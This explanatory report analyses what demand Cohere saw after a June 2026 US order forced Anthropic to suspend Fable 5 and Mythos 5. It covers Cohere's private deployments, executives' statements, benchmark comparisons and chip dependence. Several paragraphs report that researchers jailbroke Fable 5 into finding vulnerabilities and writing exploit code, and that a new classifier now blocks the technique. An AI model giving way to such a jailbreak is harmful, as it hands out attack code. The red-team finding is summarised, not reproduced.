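# Customer demand for Cohere after the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's top models

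## What happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and what does Cohere sell?

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) to businesses and governments. Anthropic is an American company that makes the Claude AI models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Three days later, Cohere said that businesses and governments were contacting it in large numbers. The US allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 began to return to general use the next day.

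Making an inquiry takes a buyer little effort, so the interest Cohere reported could have led to a lot of new business or very little. Judging which happened requires knowing what Anthropic's customers lost in June and what Cohere had to sell them.

### The June shutdown

The order was an export control, a government rule that limits the technology that companies may supply to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Anthropic gave most of the dates in two posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

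- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and goes on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, may use it.
- June 12: The order reaches Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time, on a Friday. Anthropic disables both models for everyone that night.
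- June 26: The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- June 30: The government lifts the controls on both models.
- July 1: Fable 5 returns to users worldwide through Anthropic's own website and tools. Customers who reach it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft get it back soon afterwards.

The shutdown lasted about two and a half weeks, from June 12 to July 1, though some US organisations got Mythos 5 back a few days earlier. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the shutdown began.

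Anthropic's models were shut down for everyone, including Americans, because the government's order targeted foreigners by nationality rather than location. It covered foreigners living in the US as well as people abroad, and included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, Fortune (2026) reported on June 13. An online service can use internet addresses to block users roughly by country, but an address does not show a user's citizenship. Business accounts make the problem worse, since one automated connection may serve hundreds of employees of many nationalities. The order also took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

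Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind. Anthropic said that evening that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had heard of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get round the safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

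By June 30 Anthropic had a fuller account. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its first statement, Anthropic had mentioned only some minor vulnerabilities, not exploit code. It argued that the finding was still minor because weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

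Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. The government disclosed much less. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported on July 1. That goal is vaguer than fixing one jailbreak, and a foreign customer would have learned little from it about what might trigger another order.

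Fable 5 was also slightly more restrictive when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Every Claude model except the two named in the order, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout the shutdown. Anthropic protested that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but those people had had it for three days, and few companies can rebuild their systems around a new model that quickly. A business that had tried Fable 5 on Wednesday could go back to Opus 4.8 on Saturday. Most customers probably lost access to an upgrade while their existing systems kept working.

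The shutdown damaged the assumption that a paid-for American model would stay available. Foreign customers had the most reason to worry, since the order named them as a class and US organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. A Canadian bank or a German ministry might well ask whether the next order would cover the model it depended on. That worry can outlast the shutdown, but it is less urgent than a broken system, so a buyer who is only worried can take a year to choose a second supplier, or never choose one.

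### What Cohere was selling

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019, and the company is headquartered in Toronto, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that advised Cohere on its acquisition of Reliant AI that spring. Reliant AI makes data analysis software for the drug and healthcare industries and has offices in Montreal and Berlin. By April 2026, Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and other investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026).

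Cohere concentrates on businesses and government bodies rather than individual consumers, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Its core product is Command, a family of language models that write and analyse text. It also sells narrower models, including Embed and Rerank, which help a company search its own documents. In August 2025, PSP Investments, a Canadian pension investor with a stake in Cohere, carried an announcement that listed these models along with North, Cohere's platform for running AI assistants and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) inside a company's systems. Converge Digest described North at the time as a security-first product for building agents and automating office work.

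Cohere differs from Anthropic more in how it delivers these products than in the products themselves. Most people who use Claude send their requests to a shared service, where Anthropic or a large cloud company runs the model. Cohere mainly sells private deployment, in which its models run on the customer's own servers or in an isolated cloud. Sacra, which researches private companies, says private deployments bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue, usually through multi-year contracts.

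Anthropic could disable Fable 5 in an evening because customers reached it through services that Anthropic could close. A privately deployed model runs on the customer's own machines, such as a bank's, so it does not need the supplier to keep a service open. A government could still forbid the supplier to send updates, give support or renew a licence, and the model would then become outdated, but it would not stop working overnight.

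Anthropic and Cohere also differed in how they handled customer data, even before June 12. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and it admitted that this carried "real costs for us with customers". A hospital or a defence ministry may have rules that forbid this. With a private deployment, the customer can keep its data on its own premises.

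Private deployment takes more work than a shared service, which a developer can start using in an afternoon with a credit card. The customer has to find or rent hardware and connect the model to its own files and security systems, and someone has to maintain it all. Cohere also offers Model Vault, which gives the customer an isolated copy of the model without having to run it. But Cohere's main offering, private deployment, takes longer to buy than the service Anthropic's customers lost.

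Cohere sells all this as sovereign AI. In April, Fortune (2026) used the term for the efforts of "middle powers" such as Canada, France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates to build their own models and data centres as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* emphasised keeping data free of influence from other jurisdictions. Neither meaning quite covers the problem in June, which was that a service stopped. The term is most useful here in a stricter sense, meaning AI that a country or organisation can keep running under its own control, whatever a foreign government or supplier decides. In that sense, a system that stores its data in Frankfurt is not sovereign if an official in Washington can have the model turned off.

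### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere was already pursuing this market before the June shutdown. On April 24, 2026, it announced a plan to merge with Aleph Alpha, an AI company in Heidelberg, Germany. In the joint announcement, Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the companies promised an alternative to dependence on any single supplier and named the public sector, finance, defence and healthcare among their targets. The companies, which have a commercial interest in high estimates of demand, also cited a McKinsey projection that sovereign AI needs would make up nearly $600 billion of a yearly AI services market of more than $1 trillion.

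Schwarz Digits is the technology arm of Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. The group's companies committed €500 million (about $600 million) as lead investor in Cohere's next funding round, the Series E. The announcement called this "structured financing", a broad label for money on negotiated terms, which may include loans as well as shares. Schwarz Group had more than one reason to want the deal. It was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, as Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters, and the combined company was to offer its products on the group's cloud service, STACKIT.

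Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*, which judged the merger an acquisition in substance. A source told BetaKit the same. Aleph Alpha had once looked like a German rival to OpenAI, but it had switched from building large general models to specialised business applications, according to Reuters' *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* (2026). CFi.CN put its 2023 revenue at under €1 million. Cohere stood to gain mostly access to German ministries and industrial companies, along with research staff and a friendly cloud provider.

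Cohere and Aleph Alpha did not sign a definitive agreement until September 16, at the ALL IN 2026 conference (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). Cohere said that day that the deal still needed final regulatory approvals. It expected the combined company to have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Berlin and Toronto, with Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, becoming chief operating officer once the deal closed. At the start of October, Aleph Alpha was still releasing a language model, Kolibri, under its own name (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Aleph Alpha*). No later report of a completed merger has been found, though completion late in the year is possible.

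*‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that on October 29 Cohere announced the "first close" of its Series E, led by Schwarz Group's companies. This means that a first group of investors had committed to the funding round, not that the merger had closed. Sacra notes that Cohere did not disclose how much the first close raised.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha were separate companies until at least mid-September, so Aleph Alpha's customers that summer do not count as new Cohere customers when measuring the effect of the June shutdown. Some of the enthusiasm for Cohere also predated the shutdown. The Financial Times had reported in April that the two companies together would be worth around $20 billion, according to BetaKit. In October Bloomberg put Cohere's valuation, before the new investment, at $20.5 billion, Dina wrote. The two figures may not cover the same business, but they are little evidence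 that investors thought Cohere was worth much more after the shutdown than before.

### From an inquiry to revenue

Sales staff call an unprompted inquiry an "inbound," and it commits neither side to anything. In the days after June 12, an inbound to Cohere could have come from a government department with a budget and a deadline, or from a manager whose boss had asked what their company would do if Claude went down, and each would count the same.

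A salesperson then sorts the inquiries by finding out whether each organisation needs something Cohere makes, has money for it and has somebody with the authority to spend it. Those that pass go into the pipeline, the possible sales that a company is working on but has not yet signed. A news event probably produces a worse mix of inquiries than an ordinary week, because it prompts questions from people who had no plan to buy. Some would have wanted an instant replacement for Fable 5 as a coding assistant, and a private deployment of Command is a different sort of purchase.

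The buyer then runs a trial of the model on its own documents, usually in one department, while its lawyers and security staff review the terms. Public bodies often have to invite rival bids as well. Buyers drop out at this stage because the model does worse on their work than the one they already have, the hardware costs more than they expected, or nobody has time to run the test. The timing also hurt Cohere. Fable 5 was back on July 1, before a trial that began in late June could have got very far, and any buyer who had come only because of the outage no longer had the problem. The buyers most likely to continue were those who feared a second order.

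A signed contract is the first step that binds the customer to pay, but it may not immediately count toward annual recurring revenue (ARR). Software companies often quote this figure, which is the yearly value of the subscriptions and licences in force on a given date. A three-year contract worth $3 million adds $1 million to ARR. If the licence starts in January, a strict count adds nothing until then. One-off installation fees are excluded. Some companies include contracts that have been signed but not started, so an ARR figure without a definition deserves some caution.

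ARR can also rise for reasons unrelated to inbound inquiries, such as a price increase or an existing customer extending North from 500 employees to 5,000. It falls when a customer leaves. A jump in Cohere's ARR after June would therefore be weak evidence that the shutdown had brought in buyers, unless the new contracts could be traced to organisations that contacted Cohere because of it.

Cohere's own conversion rates from one step to the next are not public, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 organisations made contact in June, 200 were serious enough for the pipeline, 60 ran a trial and 20 signed, at an average of $500,000 a year. That would add $10 million to ARR, or about 4% of the $240 million The Next Web reported in April, which would be hard to notice in a company that was already growing quickly. If ten of the 20 had been governments paying $5 million a year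 each, the same 1,000 inquiries would have added $55 million, or 23%. The result depends much less on the number of inquiries than on who made them and how many of those organisations were still talking to Cohere in the autumn.

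## Who contacted Cohere, and what did the company say?

On Monday, June 15, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told the news programme Bloomberg Tech that the company had received a "huge number of inbounds" since the shutdown began. She said these inquiries came from businesses and governments, and that investors were also getting in touch, but she gave no figure and named no organisation. Pineau previously led Meta's Fundamental AI Research team, according to the podcast AI Inside, which interviewed her a few days after the shutdown began. Almost everything public about who contacted Cohere that month comes from her.

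### The statements in June

BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* quoted the Bloomberg interview the next day. Pineau said business customers were "looking to diversify the set of technology that they can rely on". She also described a "large number of inbounds from governments around the world", especially outside the US and China. BetaKit also reported, in its own words, that investors had come to Cohere for advice.

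Pineau went further when she spoke to the German business newspaper Handelsblatt later that week. She said "The phone has been ringing constantly" and "The pipeline is full," according to the English version in osna.fm's *Anthropic US Restrictions Propel Global Demand for Non-American AI Competitors*. A German summary of the same story, *Anthropic-Sperre treibt Nachfrage nach KI außerhalb der USA* (2026), was online by June 19, so she made both statements within a week of the order.

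The remark about the pipeline is a stronger claim than the one about the ringing phone, which only means that people were calling. If Pineau meant pipeline in the usual sense, Cohere's sales staff had already decided that many of the callers were serious prospects. A week is very little time to do that for a product that takes months to buy. More likely, the pipeline already held many deals from before June 12, or she was using the word loosely for a long list of people to call back. How full a pipeline is also depends on the number of staff available to work on it. Cohere had about 700 staff at the time, according to AFP's *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech*, so it could have had more inquiries than it could handle and still have had few by the standards of a large American software company.

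Aidan Gomez, the chief executive, gave several interviews over the same days, but he talked mostly about the lesson of the shutdown and said little about inquiries. On June 15, Hemmadi (2026), in *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*, reported that Gomez had called the US order a "massive wake-up call". Three days later Gomez told AFP it was "like everyone got cold water splashed on their face". On June 23 he told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that it had "woken everyone up" to the risk of depending on one supplier. These remarks describe how other people felt, and Gomez did not say how many of them had called Cohere.

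In an on-stage interview in France on June 18, available on Dailymotion, Gomez said that demand was "continuing to go through the roof". The interviewer had asked whether companies were getting a decent return on their AI spending. He said they were, and pointed to the revenue of Cohere and its peers. The remark is not evidence about the shutdown, because he was describing an industry-wide trend that was under way before June 12 and did not mention Anthropic's models in that answer.

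### Businesses

Pineau said the businesses wanted "core models" and a platform for "orchestration and governance". Orchestration software passes each task to a model and connects the model to a company's files and other programs. Governance covers the rules for what each employee or agent may do, and the records that let someone check what they did. Cohere sells a platform of this kind, North, so the requests she described closely match its products. That may be because businesses that wanted something else did not contact Cohere, or because she described the requests in the company's sales language.

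Her choice of the word "diversify" matters for how much Cohere could expect to earn, because a company that diversifies adds a supplier and usually keeps the one it has. A bank that already used Claude for most of its work might want Cohere only as a reserve, in case Washington issued another order. A reserve on a shared service costs little when nobody is using it. Private deployment is a worse fit, because the bank would have to pay for hardware that sat idle most of the time or else give Cohere's models some regular work. So even a serious inquiry could have led to a small contract, or to none if the bank decided that the reserve cost too much.

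It is also unclear whether these businesses were new to Cohere. BetaKit described them as potential customers, while Pineau said "business customers", which could include companies that already had a contract and called to ask whether their own service was safe.

Neither Pineau nor Gomez named a company or said which industries the callers came from. AFP says Cohere aims its products at health, finance, energy and national security, and a reasonable guess is that the callers came from those fields. On stage, Gomez singled out telecoms and "critical government workloads" as growing very fast. But he was explaining how the market had moved towards Cohere over more than five years, so his remark does not identify who called in June.

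The two companies that Gomez and AFP named had come to Cohere weeks before the shutdown, so neither counts among those that inquired in June. In May, Cohere signed partnerships with two Spanish firms, the defence company Indra and the AI software developer Multiverse Computing. Gomez said the king of Spain was present at the signing with Indra.

Pineau did not say where the worried businesses were, and her comment about the US and China applied to governments. Some of the businesses may have been American, since American customers had also lost Fable 5.

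### Governments

Pineau said less about what governments wanted to buy. They were "concerned about their own ability to access the technology", but had not necessarily asked for a product. Cohere could address that concern by selling governments models to run on their own machines. The US could also address it by guaranteeing access to friendly governments, and at least one important government was seeking such a guarantee.

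On June 17, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, met Group of Seven (G7) leaders and technology executives in Evian to discuss supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) cited a diplomat who said Macron planned to push for European access to leading models. He had already discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and planned separate meetings with executives from Meta and OpenAI. A government in that position might also contact Cohere as a fallback, but France wanted the American models back and regained access to them two weeks later.

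Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, drew a conclusion more favorable to Cohere. Two days after the order, he told reporters in Ireland that this was what could happen "with over-reliance on certain models", and that it would be wrong not to "diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Hemmadi reports that he also called for "redundancy" in the AI that countries use for security and critical systems. Both proposals would add a supplier alongside the American ones.

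Carney and Macron are the best outside support for Pineau's account, because both showed in public that governments had the concern she described. Neither said that his government had approached Cohere about buying anything. An unprompted call from Canada would have been a little odd anyway, since the Canadian and German governments were already backing Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha.

Cohere also initiated some of the contact. Gomez attended the lunch in Evian, along with Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said afterwards that he had told the leaders a democracy should hold second place in AI, behind the US, and he described Cohere on stage as "the most promising effort towards that". If an official followed up on this sales pitch the next week, Cohere might have recorded the contact as an inbound inquiry, even though its chief executive had prompted it.

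"A large number" of governments also depends on what Pineau was counting. Twenty would be a lot if she meant countries, since there are only about 200 national governments, but modest if she meant ministries, provinces, cities and state-owned companies.

### Investors

BetaKit reported that the investors wanted advice, but did not say about what. Investors with money in companies that depended on Claude had an obvious reason to ask how likely another shutdown was. Those with money to spare might have wondered whether non-American AI companies had become a better investment. Either kind of inquiry would have increased the number of calls to Cohere without adding potential customers.

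"We hope that investors will diversify their investments as a result," Pineau told Handelsblatt, so that Cohere could keep training larger models. AFP reported that same week that the company was preparing a new fundraising round. This was the Series E, which Schwarz Group had agreed in April to lead, and Cohere still had to raise most of the money.

When the first part of that round closed on October 29, the headline of Cohere's press release gave a target of C$7 billion "to Meet Surging Global Demand for Secure, Sovereign AI" (Cohere, 2026). The Canadian government put in C$1.6 billion, according to *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026). So the investors' interest led to money, at least from Ottawa, though buying a stake is different from buying software.

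### How good is the evidence?

The articles about inquiries to Cohere all rely on two interviews in which one executive, Pineau, described her own company. BetaKit took its report from her Bloomberg interview, then repeated the phrase "huge number" when it introduced a podcast, *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* The guest, Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst, could not have confirmed the inquiries because BetaKit recorded the episode before the order. The osna.fm article opens with a claim of a "sharp surge in demand" for non-American AI suppliers in general, but its only evidence is Pineau's account. Augure, a smaller AI company in Toronto, told BetaKit about a similar rise in inquiries, which makes Pineau's account more believable, though Augure had the same commercial interest in reporting one.

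The timing also makes Pineau's "huge number" weaker evidence of demand. Anthropic received the order late on a Friday afternoon, and Pineau was on Bloomberg the following Monday, so the inquiries had come in over a weekend and, at most, one working day. They would have been the quickest and least considered reactions, from people who had read the news and sent an email. She could not yet have known how many would answer when Cohere wrote back.

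There is also nothing to compare the number with. When Cohere raised $100 million in September 2025, nine months before the shutdown, it said it was expanding to meet "the increasing demand for secure and sovereign AI solutions", according to PYMNTS's *AI Firm Cohere Valued at $7 Billion After Raising $100 Million*. Its October 2026 press release used similar wording. If inquiries were already rising, some of June's would have come without the shutdown. Isolating the shutdown's effect would require at least weekly counts of first-time inquiries for a few months before and after June 12. Cohere does not appear to have published these or any other counts.

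Cohere had good reasons to talk about the calls. A buyer looking for a backup supplier wants one that will still exist in five years, and a company that everybody seems to be ringing looks like a safer choice. Investors in the Series E would have liked to hear the same thing. Gomez was also asking governments to concentrate their money on a few companies, telling Nolan that "We have to back champions and not spread our bets", and a sudden rush of interest was a useful argument that Cohere should be one of them. A stock market listing was a more distant possibility. Gomez said in 2025 that Cohere could go public "soon", but by November 2026 he was calling the timing uncertain, according to Rieger (2026), in *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?*

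None of this shows that Pineau invented the calls, which would have been risky during a fundraising round, when investors could ask to see the sales records. Exaggerating their number would have been much safer, because nobody can prove that a number was not "huge". The claim is also plausible on its face. Nolan names Cohere and the French company Mistral as among the only prominent developers of large models outside the US and China, so an organisation that suddenly wanted such a supplier had few to choose from.

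Inquiries could even understate the interest. Cohere had begun releasing some open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, including North Mini Code. Anyone with the right hardware can download such a model without speaking to a salesperson. An engineering team might have spent the last two weeks of June testing one, and Pineau would not have heard about it.

It is therefore very likely that many organisations contacted Cohere in the days after June 12, and fairly likely that more did so than in a normal week. The size of any increase is unknown, and it could have been 50% or tenfold.

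No buyer appears to have said publicly that it approached Cohere because of the shutdown, but this is only weak evidence against the claim. A company that still relies on Claude gains nothing by announcing that it is considering other suppliers, and officials rarely discuss a purchase before they have a budget for it. Signed contracts are harder to keep quiet, particularly for the many governments that have to publish what they buy.

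## Could Cohere replace what buyers had lost?

The organisations that contacted Cohere after June 12 had lost Fable 5, the highest-scoring model on the market, and some of their confidence that American models would stay available. Cohere could do a lot to restore that confidence, but it had no model close to Fable 5. Its founders talked mostly about availability.

### The founders' case

Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, argued that countries were "renting" AI from a few large companies and so giving up control of their data, their security and their access. Fortune published the article on June 17, during the G7 summit. Gomez compared the situation to depending on one source of energy, and warned that a change in one company's policy could cut off vital systems at once. He proposed three tests of whether an AI system is really sovereign:

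- The customer can adapt the model, and decides how and when to update it.
- The data stays on infrastructure inside the country, and no outside company can get into the systems remotely.
- The customer can move the same system to another cloud or to its own premises, and can keep it running if an outside service closes.

Fable 5 failed the last test in June. Customers could reach it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but Anthropic withdrew it from all three.

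In an interview six days later, Gomez told Nolan that Cohere's product differs because customers receive both the model and the software to run it, and can install them on machines with no internet connection. Cohere then has no remote access and cannot revoke the service.

Nick Frosst made a simpler argument on BetaKit's podcast. If all of a buyer's technology comes from one country that sometimes shuts off access, he said, "that's not a foundation you can build on". He deserves some credit for describing the risk before the order came.

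The two founders' arguments support different purchases. A buyer worried about depending on a single country could rent a service from any supplier outside the US. Gomez's argument rules out renting altogether, so under it a service that Cohere ran from Toronto would be no better than one that Anthropic ran from San Francisco. Gomez also wrote that the alliance between Canada and Germany gives nations "cutting-edge capability", but his article offers no evidence of how well Cohere's models perform.

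### Who can switch the model off?

Gomez's claim about access is well supported for customers who run the model on their own premises. Cohere's *Private Deployment* guide says a new customer receives a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages holding a model and the software that runs it. The customer's staff use the key to download the containers from a registry operated by Replicated, an American software distribution company. The staff can then copy the containers to an internal registry and run them on a network cut off from the internet, according to Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*.

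If a government gave Cohere the order that Anthropic received in June, Cohere could cancel the licence key, which would prevent new downloads. Cohere could not reach a copy already running in a bank's data centre, and cancelling the key should not stop that copy, because the guides describe the key as a means of downloading. The contract might oblige the bank to stop using the model. Otherwise, the government would have to act against the bank, and a foreign government has fewer ways to do that.

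The customer would still lose updates and support. Releasebot's *Cohere Release Notes* (2026) lists a North update on November 17 that fixed security vulnerabilities. A customer cut off the day before would have kept a working system with known vulnerabilities. Isolating the network would reduce the risk, because an attacker would first have to get inside, but few banks would accept unpatched software for long. The customer would probably have months to find a replacement, whereas Fable 5's users had no notice.

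Command A+, Cohere's most capable language model, offers even better protection. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Command A+* describes it as open source, and Cohere publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model without a contract. This is a problem for Cohere's business, because buyers who only want protection against a shutdown can get it free from Cohere or any other developer of open-weight models. Cohere has to earn its money from support, North and its search products.

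Many of Cohere's customers do not run its models on their own premises, and the protection depends on who operates the machines.

| Where the model runs | Who operates the machines | Who could stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own premises | The customer | Only the customer |
| Private cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle or another cloud company | The cloud company |
| Model Vault | Cohere | Cohere |
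| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* says a private cloud gives "similar yet somewhat less rigorous protection" than the customer's own hardware. A Model Vault customer also fails Gomez's test on updates, because Cohere's *Model Vault* page says Cohere will handle deployment, maintenance and updates. Microsoft's *Cohere-command-a-plus-05-2026* listing describes the model as "managed by Microsoft", so an order to Microsoft could remove it much as the June order removed Fable 5.

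Private deployments bring in an estimated 85% of Cohere's revenue. Sacra's *Cohere Earns 85% From Private Deployments* defines them as models running in the customer's "own cloud or data center". Some of that revenue may therefore come from systems on American clouds, which a US order could still interrupt.

### How far behind are Cohere's models?

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. In May, it gave Cohere's Command A+ a score of 37, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models (*Cohere launches open weights model Command A+*, 2026). Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its launch on June 9 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

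Customers who wanted the closest replacement for Fable 5 had better choices than Cohere. On June 16, during the shutdown, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a revised index on which Fable 5 scored 60. Buyers could still use two other American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 55.

Cohere has probably fallen further behind since. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, while Command A+ is still the highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' *Cohere* page. On Artificial Analysis' current index, which dates from October, Fable 5.2 scores 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*) and Fable 5.1 scores 50 (*Claude Fable 5.1*). Command A+ scores 6, against a median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size (*Command A+*).

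Command A+'s score fell from 37 in May to 6 in October because the new index has different and harder tests, not because the model got worse. Scores from the old and new indexes are not comparable, including Fable 5's 64.9 and Fable 5.2's 65. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives equal weight to coding, science, knowledge work and general questions. A company that wants help searching contracts has little use for a physics score, so the results for separate tasks are more informative than the overall score.

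### Coding and long tasks

Cohere was furthest from being a substitute in coding. Opper's *Command A+* listing, which collects independent test results, gives Cohere's model 0% on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept an AI agent's code changes. The model gets 1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks.

Command A+ scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, an older test of the same kind. VentureBeat noted that Cohere's previous model had scored only 3%, but that Command A+ still trailed the newest Chinese open-weight models at this kind of work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it was among the leaders on Terminal-Bench Hard.

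Cohere also released a coding model, North Mini Code, on the same day that Anthropic released Fable 5. It is small enough to run on modest hardware, and it scored 27.6 on the index in use that week, about nine points below Command A+. A developer could use it for short edits on a machine with no internet connection, but it would have been a poor replacement for Fable 5 for building whole features.

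Fable 5.2 takes an average of 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task on the current index, while Cohere's Command A+ takes three and a half minutes. Many office jobs do not need that much effort. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, found in the review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model was no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes but had an advantage on difficult, complex or long tasks. A buyer with simple needs might therefore not miss the top Claude model. Command A+ is still not an equal choice, because it scores 6 on the index and Opus 5.5 scores 58.

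### Search, translation and office work

Cohere was a much better fit for document search. A typical system uses a model such as Embed to turn every document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers. Rerank then sorts these passages by relevance, and a language model uses the best ones to write an answer.

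Fable 5 could do only the last of these jobs, so Embed and Rerank would more often work alongside a Claude model than replace one. Cohere reported in *Embed 5* (September 30) that its new Pro version had the highest average score of any search model it tested and was particularly strong on financial data and PDFs. Cohere ran these tests itself, but it has specialised in search for years, so the claim is more plausible than a similar one about coding would be.

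To replace the whole system, the customer would also need Command A+ to read the passages and write the answers. The model seldom makes things up, which is useful for this work, and in May it ranked first on a measure of how often models avoid doing so. For every 100 factual questions, it answered only about 9 correctly and 13 incorrectly, and it refused or gave incomplete answers to the other 78. It therefore avoided giving a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

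Poor general knowledge matters less when the search has already found a document containing the answer. But the test supplied no documents, so it is only indirect evidence of how faithfully the model would report what a contract says. In Opper's listing, Command A+ also scores 53% for reasoning over long texts and 1% on GDP.pdf, a demanding test of professional work with documents. Command A+ could probably find and quote the notice period in a lease, but an analyst comparing 30 loan agreements would want a stronger model.

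Command A+ handles 48 languages, up from 23 for its predecessor, and the list in Cohere's documentation includes all 24 official languages of the European Union. The news aggregator PulseAugur, summarizing Cohere's posts, says the model beat Google Translate and Mistral Medium 3.5 at translating major European languages. These are Cohere's own results, and they don't include a comparison with Claude. Buyers could probably switch to Command A+ for translation without losing much, but they should first test it on their own documents.

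For office automation, Cohere was selling an earlier version of North in June, which it replaced with North 2 on October 5. According to *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform* (Riley, 2026), the new version can carry out multi-step tasks, ask a person to approve sensitive steps, and produce slides or dashboards. It connects to office software such as Slack and SharePoint.

How well Command A+ works depends on the task. It scored 81% on a test that simulates customer service for a telephone company, where the agent follows set procedures, but 2% on AutomationBench, which covers work across business software. A company could reasonably use it for routine requests with clear rules, but would need to supervise it on anything more open-ended.

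Cohere's *North 2* announcement also says that customers can use other companies' models in the platform. A company could normally run North with a Claude model and switch to Command A+ if Claude went down. It could keep its connections to files, permissions and approval steps in place, but would have to test its agents with both models. This makes Cohere a more practical backup than it was in June.

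Cohere could substitute for Fable 5 in document search, translation and simple office tasks. The evidence is strongest for document search. In coding and long agent work, Cohere was at most a backup, and a bad one while Opus 4.8 was still available.

### Cohere's own dependence on the US

A buyer who moved to Cohere would still depend on American companies. The installation instructions for Cohere's models specify Nvidia chips, and Riley reports that Cohere is counting on Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips to reduce the cost of running North. AMD, the best-known alternative supplier, is also American. If the US imposed a new export control, chips that a customer already owns would keep working, but the customer might be unable to buy more, and Cohere could have trouble getting enough to train its next models.

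Cloud services are easier to replace. Cohere says its models can run on any private cloud with suitable hardware, so a European customer could choose a European provider such as Schwarz Group's STACKIT. But moving there in an emergency would take time, so a customer that relied on Amazon's cloud would be safer if it already kept a copy of the model elsewhere.

American investors are a smaller worry. Nvidia owns part of Cohere, but a minority shareholder cannot normally turn off a product, and the US government has more direct ways to apply pressure. US export rules can cover some foreign products made with American technology. It is legally unclear whether the government could use them against a Canadian model trained on Nvidia chips.

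Gomez accepts that full independence is unrealistic. He told Nolan that most countries cannot own every layer of the technology and should find "multiple partners for those layers". He also said that one of the first lessons of computer science is to avoid a "single point of failure". His answer is good for clouds, where there are several partners to choose from, but weak for chips, because Nvidia looks very much like a single point of failure.

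Canadian law also poses some risk to Cohere's customers. Canada could in principle use its export permit system to stop Cohere from supplying a particular country. The United States might also press Canada to copy an American restriction, as it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to limit exports of chipmaking equipment. Once the merger with Aleph Alpha closes, Cohere's second headquarters in Berlin would also give the German government and the EU more authority over the company.

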